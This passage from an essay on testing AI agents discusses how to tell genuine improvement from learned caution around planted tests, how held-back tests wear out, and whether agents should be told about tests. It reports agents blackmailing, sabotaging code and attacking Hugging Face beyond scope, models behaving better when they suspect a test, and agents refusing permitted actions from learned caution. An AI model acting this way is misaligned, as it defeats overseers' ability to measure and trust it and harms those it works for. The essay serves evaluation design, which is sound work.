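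When agents fail less often on tests that resemble nothing in their training data, better conduct is the more natural explanation. So the more closely Anthropic's added training resembled Siren, the less we can infer from the drop in Siren failures about behavior under other temptations.

### Telling better conduct from learned caution

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations.

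| Test | If conduct has improved | If the model has learned caution around tests |
|---|---|---|
| New variants of the old scenarios | Few failures | Few failures |
| Unseen kinds of scenario that resemble real work | Few failures | Many failures |
| Old scenarios with the model's suspicion suppressed | Few failures | More failures |
| Versions in which the tempting action is allowed | The model goes ahead | The model often refuses anyway |

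New variants of the old scenarios are the easiest tests to produce, but they can't distinguish between the explanations. Even the separate sandbox-escape tests described earlier used the same kind of temptation as Siren. O'Rahilly's remark that Claude may respect limits better when it believes a situation is real is some evidence against learned caution, but a developer should still test for it with kinds of misconduct that the training never covered.

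To create an unseen kind of scenario, the purchasing company has to change more than the details of the training scenarios. If the developer trained the model on offers to hide overruns, an offer to hide a larger overrun is only a variant. A better test would be a supplier that offers to do the agent's paperwork in return for orders. People who had no part in the training should write these scenarios, since they are less likely to repeat its assumptions.

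Researchers keep finding new problems when they try new kinds of scenario. A year after Anthropic reported the blackmail results, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four further failures in frontier models, including sabotaged code. The paper doesn't show that training on earlier tests caused these failures, but passing those tests clearly didn't rule them out.

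Unseen scenarios should also avoid looking like graded tasks. MINT Research's *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance* (2026) describes a hypothesis from the blogger Nostalgebraist that features such as a short task with an explicit goal or a visible score make a model switch to habits it learned for earning high grades. If that is right, a developer could write an entirely new temptation and still trigger those habits. A vague request halfway through a month of ordinary purchasing would be a better test.

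The developer can track failure rates on both familiar and unseen scenarios during training. Suppose both rates start at 20%, and training lowers them to 1% on the familiar scenarios and 8% on the unseen ones. Of the 19-point improvement on the familiar scenarios, 12 points carried over to the unseen ones, and the other 7 may be specific to situations the model had learned to recognise. A developer that tested only the familiar scenarios would be far too confident in the model.

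Held-back tests can wear out even if no model ever trains on them. Suppose the developer makes 20 versions of a model, gives each 100 held-back tests and releases the one with the fewest failures. If every version has a true failure rate of 3%, a single version has about a 5% chance of a clean record:

0.97^100 ≈ 4.8%

The chance that at least one of the 20 gets a clean record is 1 − 0.952^20 ≈ 62%, assuming independent results. The developer would probably announce a model with no failures even though it was no better than the other 19. The developer needs to run another set of tests on the chosen version and can't use those results to choose again.

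A purchasing company that rents its model can make the same mistake with instructions. If agents fall for the budget offer and the company adds "refuse any offer to move an overrun", the agents will pass that test without becoming more careful about anything else. The company would do better to explain why each order must be charged to the right department, and then test the agents with a different kind of scenario.

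### Should the agents know?

Keeping the tests secret gives the company the cleanest measurements while the secrecy lasts. But in the model above, it could last only about a week after the first agent discovered the tests, and the company wouldn't know when it had ended. By then the agents would know about the tests and that the company had hidden them.

The alternative is to announce from the start that some situations are tests, without saying which. This leaves less to leak, because only the details remain secret. It may also deter some misconduct, but the company can no longer measure how unsuspecting agents behave. It could announce the tests to only half its departments and compare the results, but it would have to keep the two halves' messages and memory separate, or the news would reach the other half within days.

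Honesty is another reason to announce the tests. Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude that sets out the values and conduct it wants the model to have. Anthropic says it wants future models to see the document as "an honest and sincere attempt" to help Claude understand its situation and Anthropic's motives. That aim fits better with announcing the test programme in general terms than with concealing it.

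Anthropic also asks Claude in the constitution to be honest, and wants current models not to undermine appropriate human oversight. An agent that accepted this would have a reason to cooperate with planted tests. The company could ask its agents to tell the oversight team if they spot a test, and not to tell one another, but it would have to admit that tests exist. Agents might not comply, since many of those that attacked Hugging Face knew their actions were out of scope and carried on.

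A planted test still involves a false story, such as the fictitious colleague in accounts, but an honest buyer already knows that emails from colleagues and suppliers can be untrue. An agent has much more reason to rely on its standing instructions, so the company should never put a false statement there. Anthropic did so by accident in its misconfigured exercises, when it told Claude in the prompts that its environment was a simulation, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). An agent that finds a false statement in its instructions may reasonably start to doubt the true ones.

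Once the company retires a scenario, it loses little by showing the agents what the offer was, which rule applied and how many of them broke it. But it should first retire any similar scenarios, and it should keep the tags in anything it publishes so that developers can remove the text from future training data.

### Genuine emergencies

The greatest danger of telling agents about tests is that they may dismiss a real emergency as one. Suppose a purchasing agent receives a warning that a fraudster has changed a supplier's bank details and that $50,000 will leave the account at noon. The agent believes that 95% of such warnings are tests. Checking the warning would take ten minutes and cost perhaps $10. Ignoring it would cost an average of:

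0.05 × $50,000 = $2,500

So the agent should check even when it is almost certain that the warning is fake, and the company can tell it to. But this works only if the agent loses nothing by responding to a test. If the company scores agents on how many orders they complete, it should leave out the time they spend on planted warnings. Otherwise, they will learn that ignoring warnings raises their scores. Keeping the tests secret doesn't prevent this, since agents that discover them may draw the same conclusion without having heard the company's advice to check.

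The company should also plant fewer fake emergencies than fake temptations, and reserve one channel for messages that are always real, such as an order from the oversight team to stop all payments. It could never use that channel for a secret test, though it could hold announced drills. The messages would need digital signatures to prevent forgery, and software should check each signature before an agent sees the message. The agents on OpenAI's message board invented their own signing system after one accidentally impersonated another, but at least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.
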